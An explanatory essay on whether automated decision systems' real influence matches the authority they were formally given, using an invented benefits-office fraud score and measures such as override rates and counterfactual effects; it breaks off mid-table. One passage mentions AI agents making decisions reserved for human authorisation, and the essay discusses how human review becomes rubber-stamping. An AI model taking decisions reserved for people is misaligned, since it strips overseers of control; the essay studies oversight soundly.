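# Does an automated system's influence over decisions match the authority it was given?

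## What does it mean for a system's influence to match its authority?

An automated decision system is a computer system that makes decisions about people or helps someone else make them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, include systems that automate only part of the process, with examples from university admissions, employee screening, immigration and pre-trial detention. Some of these systems decide on their own. Others formally only advise an official, who remains free to disagree. A system's influence can be greater or smaller than its formal authority, because officials may follow its advice in nearly every case or ignore a system that has permission to decide. Political philosophers, economists and lawyers have all worked on parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

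In an invented example, a benefits office handles 1,000 files a month, each about one person who receives a payment. A fraud score flags 100 files and recommends suspending payment in each. Caseworkers open only the flagged files. They suspend payment in 95 and let it continue in 5. Payment also continues in the 900 files that nobody opens. Under office policy, the score is advisory and the caseworker decides whether to suspend payment.

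### Authority on paper and influence in practice

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, which may come from law, a contract or an organisation's rules. In the benefits office, the caseworker, not the score, has this right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes it from "real authority", meaning effective control over decisions, and presents a model that explains why a superior who is short of information will rubber-stamp a subordinate's proposals.

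Authority applies to particular actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes between permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve and stop an action. The paper is about research teams, but the same distinction applies here. The score may be used to recommend a suspension, and the caseworker may order one, but nobody at the office has written down who may choose which files to open.

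A person or body delegates when it lets another person or a system decide or act on its behalf, within stated limits. A legislature lets the office run the benefit scheme, and the office lets its caseworkers suspend payments. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, hold that delegation is more than handing over work, because it also assigns responsibility and authority and so brings in accountability for the outcome. By that standard, the office has given the score 1,000 records a month to process but has delegated no decision to it.

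The decision subject is the person the decision is about, here the claimant. The other party to the relation is less obvious. Stone and Mittelstadt count both the officials who use a system and the specialists and firms who design it, because both make choices that affect decision subjects. For example, someone chose the threshold that produces 100 flags a month instead of 50, and that choice is part of the influence when the score influences a suspension.

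Effective influence is how far a system's output changes what is decided, whatever its formal role. The important word is "changes". The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, and nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who turns traffic off its usual course does have power over drivers. On Dahl's definition A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do, and he measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

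power = (probability that B responds if A acts) − (probability that B responds if A does not act)

In Dahl's illustration, the US Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 if the president does not. The president's power over this decision is the difference between the two, 0.3. If the probabilities were equal, the president would have no power over it. Dahl limited the definition to relations between people. Extending it to a fraud score is a small further step, since people build the score and other people respond to it.

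The figure of 95 in 100 does not by itself show how much influence the recommendation has. Caseworkers who read the same 100 files without seeing a score might have suspended the same 95 payments, in which case the recommendation changed nothing in those files, as in Dahl's street-corner example. If they would have suspended hardly any, the recommendation caused nearly all of the suspensions. The monthly totals are consistent with both possibilities.

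The score also has an effect earlier, because caseworkers open only the files it flags. Only the 100 flagged claimants risk suspension this month, whatever the files of the other 900 contain. Even the most conscientious caseworker can judge only the files that reach the desk. Dahl describes a similar case, in which a company president seems to run the firm because top officials comply at once with the policies the president announces. An investigator then finds that the head of the sales department first suggested every one of them. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes the same thing in government, where the official keeps the sign-off while practical control moves to "the layer that filters records and drafts decisions".

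### Mismatch in both directions

A mismatch occurs when a system's effective influence is greater or less than the authority delegated to it. The fraud score has too much influence in at least one respect, because it alone determines which claimants are scrutinized and no one authorized it to do that. If caseworkers are also following the recommendations without weighing them, the score determines the suspensions too.

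The opposite gap, where a system has less influence than authority, gets less attention. Suppose the office authorises a second program to restore suspended payments by itself as soon as a claimant's documents check out. The caseworkers distrust the program, so they ignore its output and restore payments by hand when they get round to the file. The program now has authority to decide but almost no influence. Claimants wait for money that the office had resolved to pay them at once, and a director who tells the legislature that restorations are automatic is giving it false information. From outside, this can look like healthy human control, and it may even be the better outcome if the program is bad. But caseworkers with doubts about the program could take them to whoever delegated the decision. By working around it, they have in effect withdrawn the delegation without the authority to do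 so.

A system's influence can be large and still match its authority. A program authorized to make decisions is doing what it was asked to do when it makes them. Advice should also change some decisions, or there would be little reason to have it. No fixed percentage of changed decisions marks the point where it stops being advice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs for approval to offer real protection: adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. A caseworker who has all of these may agree with a system's score 95 times in 100 and still be the one deciding. If she has four minutes per file and a supervisor who questions every disagreement with the score, she probably isn't, even if she occasionally overrides it to let a payment through.

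Judging whether influence matches authority therefore requires facts about both what a system is permitted to do and how it affects decisions. Offices tend to keep written records of permissions but may never collect facts about effects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that the companies building the most advanced AI disclose both which decisions they reserve for human authorisation and every instance in which an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of actions) made one of those decisions anyway.

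### Two meanings of "proportionate"

Calling a system's role proportionate can mean that its influence matches the authority it was granted, or that the authority itself is justified, given its aims, its benefits and the burdens it places on the people affected. The second meaning is closer to the legal one. In EU law, a proportionate measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced, according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a system can satisfy either one without the other.

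A system's influence can match its authority even when that authority is unjustified. Suppose the legislature changes the rules so that the fraud score suspends payments by itself, and the office announces this openly. The score's influence now matches its authority exactly. But suppose also that most of the suspended claimants turn out to owe nothing, many of them cannot pay the rent while they wait, and a letter asking for the missing documents would have caught the same fraud. Then the legislature should never have granted the score this authority, even though the score stays within it.

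A system's influence can also be justified without fitting its authority. The office runs another program that finds people it has underpaid and lists them for supervisors to check. Every month the supervisors approve the list unread and the money goes out. Mistakes are rare, small and in the claimant's favour. A proposal to let the program pay out directly would probably succeed, but nobody has made one. The program therefore has authority only to draw up a list, but in practice it decides payments.

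Stone and Mittelstadt offer a comparison that suggests something is wrong in this second case. Suppose you are an excellent investor who cares about a friend, and the friend spends impulsively and likes risky bets. You would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but that doesn't entitle you to manage it. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI systems that produce documents, images and software, applies the same idea to models, which need permission to take an action however high their confidence in it.

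In *Lecture I* (2024), the first of two lectures on how algorithms govern social life, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that weighing benefits against harms is not enough to justify power over others. We must also ask who holds the power and how they use it. If one party alone decides which ends are good, and the people affected disagree but cannot hold that party to account, they are not living as equals, however good the ends. Lazar allows an exception for grave and urgent threats, where unaccountable power may be the only way to achieve something that matters enough. The underpayment list does not fall under this exception, because it is not an emergency and the office could correct the problem with a memo.

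Some theorists reject this separation and hold, as Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge, that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends in a way that no feasible alternative could improve on. On that view, the underpayment program's results would largely settle whether it was legitimate. It is still useful to ask separately whether a system's influence matches its authority and whether its results are good, because the two problems call for different remedies. The benefits office could reduce the fraud score's influence to match its advisory role, for instance by having caseworkers open some unflagged files too. It could also remove the word "advisory" from the policy and write that the score decides. That one-sentence change would eliminate the mismatch but do nothing for a claimant whose payment stopped by mistake. An office judged only on whether influence matches authority therefore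 has good reason to rewrite the policy, while an office judged only on results has no particular reason to tell anyone who is deciding.

### Five criteria

Five criteria help to judge a system's role. In the table, "fit" means whether the system's influence matches the authority it was granted, and "justification" means whether that authority is warranted.

| Criterion | The question for the benefits office | Bears on |
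|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Is it morally permissible for the people who hold this power over claimants to hold it, however well they use it? | Both |
| Benefit | Does the score achieve something worthwhile that the office would not achieve without it? | Justification |
| Safety | How often and how badly does acting on the score hurt people, and can the office undo the harm? | Justification |
| Discrimination | Does the score's influence fall more heavily on some groups of claimants without good reason? | Mainly justification, sometimes fit |
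| Contestability | Can a claimant in practice learn of a suspension, question it and get it reversed? | Both |

Legitimacy bears on fit because any influence beyond what the system was granted is power that nobody gave it. It bears on justification because how well a grant justifies the system's influence depends on the granter's right to make it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) says that the chain of authorisation must end in a human decision-maker when decisions involve fundamental rights, coercion or irreversible consequences. The benefits office formally complies, since its chain runs from the legislature through the office to a caseworker, but whether it complies in substance depends on what the caseworker does with the file.

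Discrimination can become a matter of fit if caseworkers readily depart from the score for some claimants but almost never for others. The score is then only advice in the first group's cases but nearly decides the second's, although the same policy covers both. Contestability also affects fit, because a claimant who is told that "a caseworker decided" will argue with the caseworker's reasons. If the caseworker had no reasons beyond the score, the appeal won't address the actual basis for the decision.

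A good result on one criterion cannot make up for a missing answer on another. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives an example close to the invented office, a system that classifies benefit claims correctly but leaves the people affected with no meaningful way to challenge the rule behind it. Making the system more accurate would not give them one. Stone and Mittelstadt make a parallel point about legitimacy. Accuracy, fairness, efficiency and ways to contest a decision all concern how someone exercises power, not why that person should have it. Legitimate authority does not improve the decisions either, since an office that has it can still run a score that catches little fraud and stops the wrong people's payments.

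## How can a system come to decide more than it was authorised to decide?

A system can gain a great deal of influence through workflow choices that don't look like grants of power. The benefits office bought a fraud-scoring tool to help its caseworkers. They had time for about 100 files a month, and someone set the score threshold to flag about 100. Each step was sensible, but together they meant that the score determined whom the office investigated. Nobody had decided that it should, and on paper the caseworkers still made the decision.

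### The files nobody opens

Some of the 900 claimants whose files stay closed may be committing fraud. Others may be getting less than the office owes them, which a caseworker reading the file could have noticed. The office has no record of a decision in any of these cases, but the score still affected them. It guaranteed scrutiny for 100 claimants and removed the 1 in 10 chance that the other 900 would have had if caseworkers had picked 100 files at random.

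In hiring, a system that only makes recommendations can in effect reject applicants if nobody reads the applications it doesn't recommend. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4 million job applications that went through pymetrics, a vendor whose models score applicants on how they play a set of online games. The models did not recommend 41.8% of the applications. Each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read, so a person probably never saw the ones the models turned down. The data can't confirm this because they contain the vendor's recommendations but not the employers' actions. In smaller applicant pools, according to earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, people in the bottom half of a ranking can still make the short list 18% to 31% of the time.

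Niu describes the same mechanism in Tang dynasty China. After a rebellion, the emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they gave the job to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers but came to control which reports reached the emperor first. They did not always need to falsify anything, because a report of famine that arrives after the emperor has approved a military campaign has no effect on the campaign.

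Ranking can affect which files people review and how they read them. In a normal month the caseworkers review all 100 flagged files, so the order matters little. If half the team is off sick and they finish only 50, the order determines which 50 claimants are at risk. A rank or label can also affect how a caseworker interprets a file. According to Niu, officers at the tax authority in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could in theory review each case. But once an algorithm had classed an applicant as high-risk, the case was sent to strict enforcement and debt collection, and the label worked as a presumption of guilt.

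Someone also has to choose what the score measures. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that this choice comes before any final decision, when need is turned into a predicted cost or merit into a score. The benefits office wants to find fraud, but if the vendor trained the score on past suspensions, it flags claimants who resemble those the office suspended before, and they may not be the ones committing fraud.

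### Drafts, defaults and the price of disagreeing

If each flag arrives with a suspension letter already written, the caseworker can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to work out what is wrong with the letter and write something else. The Ming emperors had a similar arrangement. After the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380, no single ruler could answer all the memorials coming in from the provinces, so secretaries attached a slip to each one with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve a reply, in vermilion ink. But rejecting a slip meant starting again, and in Niu's account the slips in effect became the decisions.

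A draft also narrows the options a caseworker is likely to consider. The letter proposes suspension, so the obvious options are to send it or not. Asking the claimant for the missing documents might settle the matter in a week, but the caseworker has to think of that herself.

A default determines what happens when nobody acts. At the office, payments continue unless a caseworker stops them. The office could reverse this for flagged files, stopping payment on the fifth day unless a caseworker steps in. The policy could still give caseworkers the final word. But in the month when they finish only 50 files, payments to the other 50 claimants would stop without anyone having decided to stop them.

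Disagreeing with a flag can also take longer than agreeing with it. Say that agreeing takes 4 minutes and overriding takes 24, because the caseworker has to write a justification for her supervisor. If the team has 500 minutes a month for flagged files, it has time for 95 agreements and 5 overrides (95 × 4 + 5 × 24 = 500). This is the office's actual split, and it would be the same whether 5 or 40 of the flags were wrong.

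Overriding the score may also carry a personal risk. Niu argues that a caseworker who overrides it and turns out to be wrong has to answer for ignoring an advanced tool, while one who follows it into error can often blame the tool. Niu compares this to the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao, who presented a deer at court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. At a benefits office, much milder pressure might deter a caseworker, such as an awkward question at the monthly review.

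### Automation bias

These mechanisms would all work even on a caseworker with perfect judgment. Automation bias, by contrast, is a failure of judgment in which a person tends to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as when the caseworker suspends a payment although a payslip in the file explains the discrepancy. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, the caseworker might open a file because a claimant outside the 100 phoned about a change of address, and overlook a forged document because the score is low.

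In one experiment, all the pilots shut off an engine when a false automated alert instructed them to. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the power to idle in response to such an alert. If caseworkers are like these pilots, asking them whether they follow the score blindly will reveal little.

Following a system that is usually right is often sensible, and it is hard for an outside observer to tell when doing so becomes bias. Niu, drawing on a review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, treats reduced vigilance as a rational adaptation, in which people monitoring a system that rarely fails turn their attention to other work. Making the system more reliable therefore makes it less likely that anyone will be watching when it does fail.

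### Why a sensible official stops checking

A similar result arises without any bias in an economic model by Aghion and Tirole. A superior has formal authority over a choice between projects, and a subordinate proposes one. The superior can always overrule the proposal, but if she hasn't found out what the projects are worth, she would have to choose another without knowing whether it is one of the very bad ones. She therefore approves the proposal, as long as the subordinate's interests are not too far from her own. The subordinate then has real authority over the choice, even though the formal authority is still the superior's.

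Overload and urgency increase the subordinate's real authority. A superior in charge of many people has less attention for each. The sooner a decision loses its value, the less time she spends investigating, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking. In this theory, overload also has a benefit, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when they know the boss is too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best with some overload. But a fraud score is produced the same way however busy the caseworkers are, so an overloaded benefits office loses control and gets no extra initiative in return.

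Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI to this model. The benefits office (the principal) gives the final say either to the caseworker (the human agent) or to the AI. The caseworker then chooses how much effort e to put into finding out which action is best. She succeeds with probability e, and the effort lowers her own payoff by g(e). The AI identifies the office's preferred action with probability E, without lowering anyone's payoff. The one without the final say can report what it has learned, and the other then chooses. If neither has learned anything, the result is a neutral option, such as leaving the file as it is.

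Let b be what the caseworker gains when her own preferred action goes ahead, and βb what she gains from the office's preferred action, where β is at most 1. If she has the final say, her payoff is:

payoff = e·b + (1 − e)·E·β·b − g(e)

With probability e she learns the answer and acts on it. With probability (1 − e)·E she has learned nothing but the AI has, and she accepts its recommendation. She increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it brings:

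(1 − Eβ)·b = g′(e)

Here g′(e) is the added burden on the caseworker of making a little more effort. The left side shrinks as E grows, because a caseworker with a better AI gains less from finding out for herself. If the AI's decision is final, the condition becomes (1 − E)·b = g′(e). She then makes no more effort than before, and less if β is below 1.

If g(e) = e²/2, b = 1 and β = 0.9, the caseworker's effort is 1 − 0.9E. The table shows what happens when the AI improves and she keeps the final say.

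| Who settles the case | E = 0.5 | E = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker, from her own knowledge: e | 55% | 28% |
| The AI's recommendation, which she accepts: (1 − e)·E | 22.5% | 57.6% |
| Neither, so the file stays as it is: (1 − e)·(1 − E) | 22.5% | 14.4% |

The share of cases settled by the AI's recommendation rises from less than a quarter to more than half, although no rule has changed. Only part of the increase comes directly from the better AI. If the caseworker had kept her effort at 0.55, the AI's recommendations would have settled 36% of cases. The other 21.6 percentage points come from her doing less. The AI is influencing her in Dahl's sense, not merely agreeing with her, because in these cases she would have left the file alone if it had recommended nothing.

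Formal authority still affects who decides. If the office gave the AI the final say with E at 0.8, the caseworker's effort would fall to 0.2. The AI would then settle 80% of cases and the caseworker 4%.

An office that expects its staff to make less effort when they have a good AI may prefer a worse one. Athey and colleagues show that an organisation can gain by making its AI less reliable than it could be, or even by choosing an "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations the human dislikes, because either makes the human work harder. This would only partly protect claimants, since staff would still accept some of the bad recommendations.

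The model leaves out a good deal. In its basic version, the AI either correctly identifies the office's preferred action or gives no output, whereas a fraud-scoring system scores everyone and is sometimes wrong. In the model, the caseworker knows exactly how capable the AI is, can verify its output, and never follows it when it contradicts what she knows. She has no deadline or supervisor, and nobody selects her files. Only the office and the caseworker have payoffs, so harm to a claimant counts only if one of them cares about it.

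The percentages also depend on the numbers chosen. With this cost function, a caseworker without any AI would find the right answer every time, which no real caseworker does. The direction of the change is more robust, because whenever each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last, a better AI reduces human effort and increases the share of cases settled by recommendation. The model produces this result without automation bias, time pressure or fear of blame, each of which would probably raise the share further.

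### What the cross-country evidence can support

The Chinese cases show how power can move to whoever routes the documents and drafts the answers. Niu chose the three dynasties because each shows one bottleneck particularly clearly, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Niu also runs a statistical test on ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024, using 80 observations, each covering one country in one year. It compares a United Nations index of online government services with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, the probability that the database contained any incident from that country in the following year was about 10 percentage points lower. This estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A second version meets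 the threshold, but uses only 48 observations from six countries. The rate of incidents per inhabitant showed no clear relation to the index.

Niu interprets the pattern as a sign that digitised administrations absorb failures before the public sees them. That may be right, but neither variable measures influence. The index covers online services, not whether officials follow AI recommendations, and the database records only failures that became public. A country whose officials catch errors early would look the same in the database as one whose officials hide them. Niu concedes this and calls the study a plausibility probe.

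The result for the incident rate is also problematic, because Niu describes it as applying only once an incident has come to light, but the estimate uses all 80 observations. If digitisation generally hid failures, the overall incident rate should fall as well. The estimate shows no clear fall, though it is imprecise. The case for Niu's account therefore rests on the mechanisms, which an office can look for in its own workflow.

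### One score, many offices

Suppose that 40 offices buy the fraud score from the same vendor. If the vendor lowers the threshold so that each office gets 100 flags a month instead of 50, that one change puts 2,000 more claimants a month under scrutiny. Before the offices shared a score, a strict team of caseworkers in one town had no effect on claimants in the next. Each office authorised the score as advice on its own files, but no office authorised, or could have authorised, the vendor to set the threshold for the whole country.

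Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single employer with a poor screening method does not wrong applicants merely by being arbitrary, because employers have no duty to pursue their own aims efficiently. But when many employers use the same method, all of them reject the people it wrongly screens out. Excluding someone from a whole area of life requires a justification, which an arbitrary method cannot provide. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random among equally good models so that the errors do not always affect the same people.

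Bommasani and colleagues found some evidence of such exclusion. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% got no recommendation for any of them. If ten independent models each rejected 41.8% of applicants, all ten would reject about 0.02% of people, although actual rejection rates vary by position. Few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. Most were assessed by different pymetrics models, and pymetrics reused their stored game results for 330 days.

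That comparison treats applicants as interchangeable, but some would do badly with ten separate recruiters too. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with made-up résumés at 108 large US companies, where total rejection was about as common as chance predicts. But the experimenters had designed those résumés to be equally appealing, so one would expect a result close to chance. Shared software probably explains part of the 4%, but it is hard to say how much. The exclusion was also incomplete. When the vendor ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them.

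Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture shuts out more people. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work however many algorithms the employers use, because the runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. They accept that separate algorithms would give more people a job if firms hired everyone above a fixed score. But they think this is unrealistic, because the number of jobs would then depend on the number of algorithms.

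Stopping one person's benefit payment does not free a place for someone else, as rejecting a job applicant does. Suppose each claimant receives housing, childcare and disability payments from three separate offices, and each office suspends 10% of its cases. If all three offices follow one shared score, 10% of claimants lose all three payments and 90% lose nothing. If they follow three independent scores, only 0.1% lose all three, but 27.1% lose at least one. The total number of suspensions is the same, but the shared score concentrates them on fewer people. A family that loses all three payments at once is probably in more trouble than three families that each lose one.

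Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that relying on one algorithm loses information, because separate algorithms make different mistakes that partly cancel out. In a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms can each gain by switching to a shared algorithm that is more accurate than their own, yet together hire worse people than if neither had switched. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the loss, if this were practical. However, discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one system than in forty.

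Sharing a score is therefore not wrong in itself, but it can cause an error that a claimant could cope with once to recur at one office after another. No single office is likely to notice the repetition, because each sees only its own 100 files.

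## How can a system's influence on a decision be measured?

One way to measure a system's influence is to examine its formal design, which sets out who acts at each step. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a ten-level scale for deciding which functions to automate and how far. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. At level 10 it acts without regard to anyone. One system can have different levels for different functions. The fraud score is at level 5 for suspending payments but much higher for choosing which files to open, because no caseworker approves that choice.

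Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, not just degree. At level 5 the human is a gate, because the process produces nothing without her. At level 6 she is a switch, because the process finishes by itself and she can only stop or change it. The caseworker is a gate for suspensions. If the office stopped payments on the fifth day unless someone stepped in, she would become a switch, even if she still read the same files in the same way.

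Timing also matters for a switch. A caseworker with five days to veto a decision can change the outcome for this month's claimant, while a manager who resets the threshold after reading the monthly figures can only affect later claimants.

Neither classification measures actual influence. Baum and Laux accept that a person who must click "approve" is still a gate even if she exercises no judgment. Whether the caseworker is a gate depends on what would happen if she did nothing. Measuring the score's influence requires knowing what would happen if the score were missing, which no description of the workflow can show.

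### Agreement, overrides and switches

The easiest figures to collect are the agreement rate and the override rate:

agreement rate = decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions with a recommendation

override rate = 1 − agreement rate

Decisions matched the system's recommendation in 95% of the 100 flagged files and differed in 5%. These rates depend on which files are counted. If the office treated every unflagged file as a recommendation to keep paying, it could report 995 matches in 1,000, or 99.5%, although nobody opened the 900 unflagged files.

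Agreement can come from influence or from two independent judgments that happen to coincide. One way to separate them is to ask people for their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them had participants decide, see the advice, and then revise if they wished. This makes it possible to calculate:

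switch fraction = decisions changed to match the recommendation ÷ decisions that differed from it at first

The denominator leaves out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that those cases don't show whether she relied on the advice or on her own judgment.

Suppose the caseworkers first read the 100 files without the score and decide to suspend 60 payments. After seeing the score, they suspend those 60 and 35 more. They have switched in 35 of the 40 cases where they had disagreed with the score, or 87.5%. If they had first decided to suspend 93 and ended with the same 95, they would have switched in 2 of 7 cases, or 29%.

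If the office later learns which flags were correct, it can separate the switches that fixed a mistake from those that introduced one. Suppose 20 of the 40 disputed flags were right and 20 were wrong, and the caseworkers switched to the system's answer on 18 of the right ones and 17 of the wrong ones. Researchers would report a relative AI reliance of 90% (18 of 20 mistaken first answers corrected) and a relative self-reliance of 15% (3 of 20 correct first answers kept). These caseworkers defer to the score almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

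Asking for a first answer takes time, and committing to one in writing may make a caseworker think harder than usual or be less willing to change her mind. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies used crowd workers or other novices, who had no professional stake in the task.

### Weight of advice

Some decisions are amounts. If a program estimates how much a claimant has to repay, the useful question is how far the caseworker moves towards its figure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the standard measure:

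weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A caseworker who first thinks the debt is $400, sees a recommendation of $1,000 and settles on $700 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored it, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If she starts at $990 and drops to $970 because she finds another payslip, her weight is −2, although her first estimate was only $10 below the recommendation.

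The weight of advice also counts changes people would have made without the advice, since they sometimes change their minds when given a second look. Randomly assigning people to different recommendations corrects for this, because such changes are equally likely in each group and cancel out when the groups are compared. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each employee was then randomly shown either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios.

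Choi and colleagues also found that 81% of participants revised their choices, and those who did moved about half as far as the recommendation suggested. The recommendation's influence was therefore incomplete partly because some participants didn't revise at all. The 37% measures the effect of getting one recommendation instead of the other. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show what participants would have chosen if they had reconsidered on their own.

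### Counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect compares decisions made with the system's output and decisions made without it:

counterfactual effect = share suspended when caseworkers see the score − share suspended when they do not

This is Dahl's measure of power, applied to the score instead of the president's television appeal. In the benefits office, the first share is 95%. The table shows how the measured influence changes with the second share.

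| Measure | Caseworkers alone would suspend 60 | Caseworkers alone would suspend 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Switch fraction, if nobody moves away from the score | 87.5% | 29% |
| Counterfactual effect | 35 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

If nobody moves away from the recommendation, the effect equals the share of cases in which people would have disagreed, multiplied by the switch fraction (0.40 × 0.875 = 0.35). A small effect therefore doesn't prove that caseworkers decide independently. They might defer to the score whenever they disagree with it, but rarely disagree. In that case, the effect would grow if the vendor changed the model and it began to flag different people.

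The effect is also a net figure, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. With the score, 5 flagged claimants keep their payments, and in the second scenario 7 would keep them without it. If those 7 include the 5, the score changed 2 decisions, but if they are entirely different people, it changed 12. Changes in both directions are possible because a caseworker who distrusts the score may search a flagged file harder and find an innocent explanation. Comparing one group of files with another can't show how many decisions changed within that range, because each file is in only one group.

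More changes can cancel out when a system recommends different things for different people. Suppose caseworkers review 50 high-scoring and 50 low-scoring files. Without the scores, they suspend 30 in each group. With the scores, they suspend 45 in the high-scoring group and 15 in the low-scoring group. The total is 60 both times, so the net effect is zero, but at least 30 decisions have changed.

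Opposite effects may have cancelled out in a Wisconsin trial reported by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Risk scores had little overall effect on a judge's bail decisions, but preliminary data showed signs of more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the scores rated as risky. An average can also dilute an effect concentrated in a few cases. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo found that a child-protection score changed decisions for the children at highest predicted risk but made little difference to the rest. An office should therefore report the effect separately for each range of scores.

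### Estimating what would have happened without the score

The office can see the 95 suspensions but must estimate the 60 and the 93 from files that caseworkers decide without the score. Those files need to be comparable with the others.

The most direct method is to show the score for randomly chosen cases and hide it for the rest. In the Wisconsin trial, clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. Prosecutors could not steer cases into one group, because only a clerk knew which number came next.

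Caseworkers at the benefits office open only flagged files, so hiding the score would not hide the recommendation. The office would also have to mix in some unflagged files, so that caseworkers could not assume that every file they received had been flagged.

This design also assumes that seeing a score on one file does not affect how a caseworker decides the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this because people like to be consistent. A caseworker who sees a score on only half her files may settle into a routine that ignores it. In one of their models, the probability that she follows the score when she disagrees with it is b + a·s, where s is the share of her past files that came with a score.

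Suppose b is 0.375, a is 0.5, and she would disagree with 40 of the 100 flags. If every file shows a score, she gives way on 87.5% of the flags she would disagree with, and the effect is 35 points. In a trial that shows only half the scores, she gives way on 62.5% of them, and the effect is 25 points. The trial's result would be accurate for the trial's own conditions but 10 points too low for the office's normal practice, in which every file shows a score.

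The trial can also overstate the effect if caseworkers tire of flags as they pile up, because hiding half the flags keeps caseworkers more responsive. Raji and Liu derive these results from models and simulations, so the results show what could go wrong, not how often it does. Imai and colleagues had tested for influence between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the proportion with scores the same, so it could not detect any effect of that proportion.

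Their remedy is to randomise by decision-maker, so that some caseworkers always see the score and others never do. This needs many caseworkers, since a small group might be unusually strict by chance, and the two groups must not share information. The same design can be used to estimate how often people accept advice, without asking them for a first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates how much more often the advised group agreed with the AI than the unaided group did, then divides that by the share of unaided people who disagreed with it. For the benefits office this is (95 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60), again 87.5%. However, the calculation records a zero whenever people moved away from the advice, so it discards the opposite movements that a net effect already tends to hide.

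An organisation that won't withhold the score from half its staff may still be willing to introduce it team by team. Each month, it can then compare suspensions in teams that have the score with suspensions in teams still waiting for it. The teams' order should be random, or at least unrelated to anything else that affects suspensions. A before-and-after comparison in one team is weaker because it can't separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time, such as a new instruction from the director.

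The office can estimate the effect of a flag without an experiment by comparing a year of claimants just above the score threshold with those just below it. The claimant ranked 100th gets a flag and the claimant ranked 101st does not, though they probably differ very little. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of Wisconsin schools that used this method and found that risk scores had small effects on student success. The method works only if nobody can push a case across the threshold and nothing else changes there. It provides little information about claimants with very high scores. At the benefits office, it would measure the combined effect of opening the file and recommending suspension, because both happen at the same threshold.

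### When using the tool changes the person

All these designs need decisions made without the score, but a caseworker who has used it for a year may no longer decide as she once did, even when it is hidden. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate a tool's influence today from what past use has done to the person. They define them for outcomes, such as a patient's health, but the same comparisons work for decisions. Here are invented figures for the twelfth month of a trial at the benefits office:

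| Caseworkers' experience | Suspensions per 100 flagged files in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had the score | 60 |
| See the score for the first time in month 12 | 80 |
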